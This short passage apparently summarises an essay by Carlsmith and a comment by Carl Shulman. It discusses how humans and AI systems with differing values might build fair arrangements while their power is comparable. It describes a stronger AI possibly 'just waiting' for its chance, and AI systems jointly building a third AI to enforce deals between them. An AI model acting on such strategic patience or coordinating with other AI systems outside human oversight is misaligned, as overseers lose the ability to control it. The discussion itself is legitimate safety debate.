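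But the weaker side can't easily tell whether the stronger side is nice or just waiting. Carlsmith therefore thinks it matters what humans and AI systems with different values do while they still have comparable power. They could use that time to build arrangements that both sides consider fair and have reason to support. In the comments, Carl Shulman suggests that two AI systems that distrust each other could openly build a third to carry out their agreement, then take turns handing it small amounts of their resources. If one stopped, the other would have lost very little. But they would have to begin while each still had something the other couldn't take.
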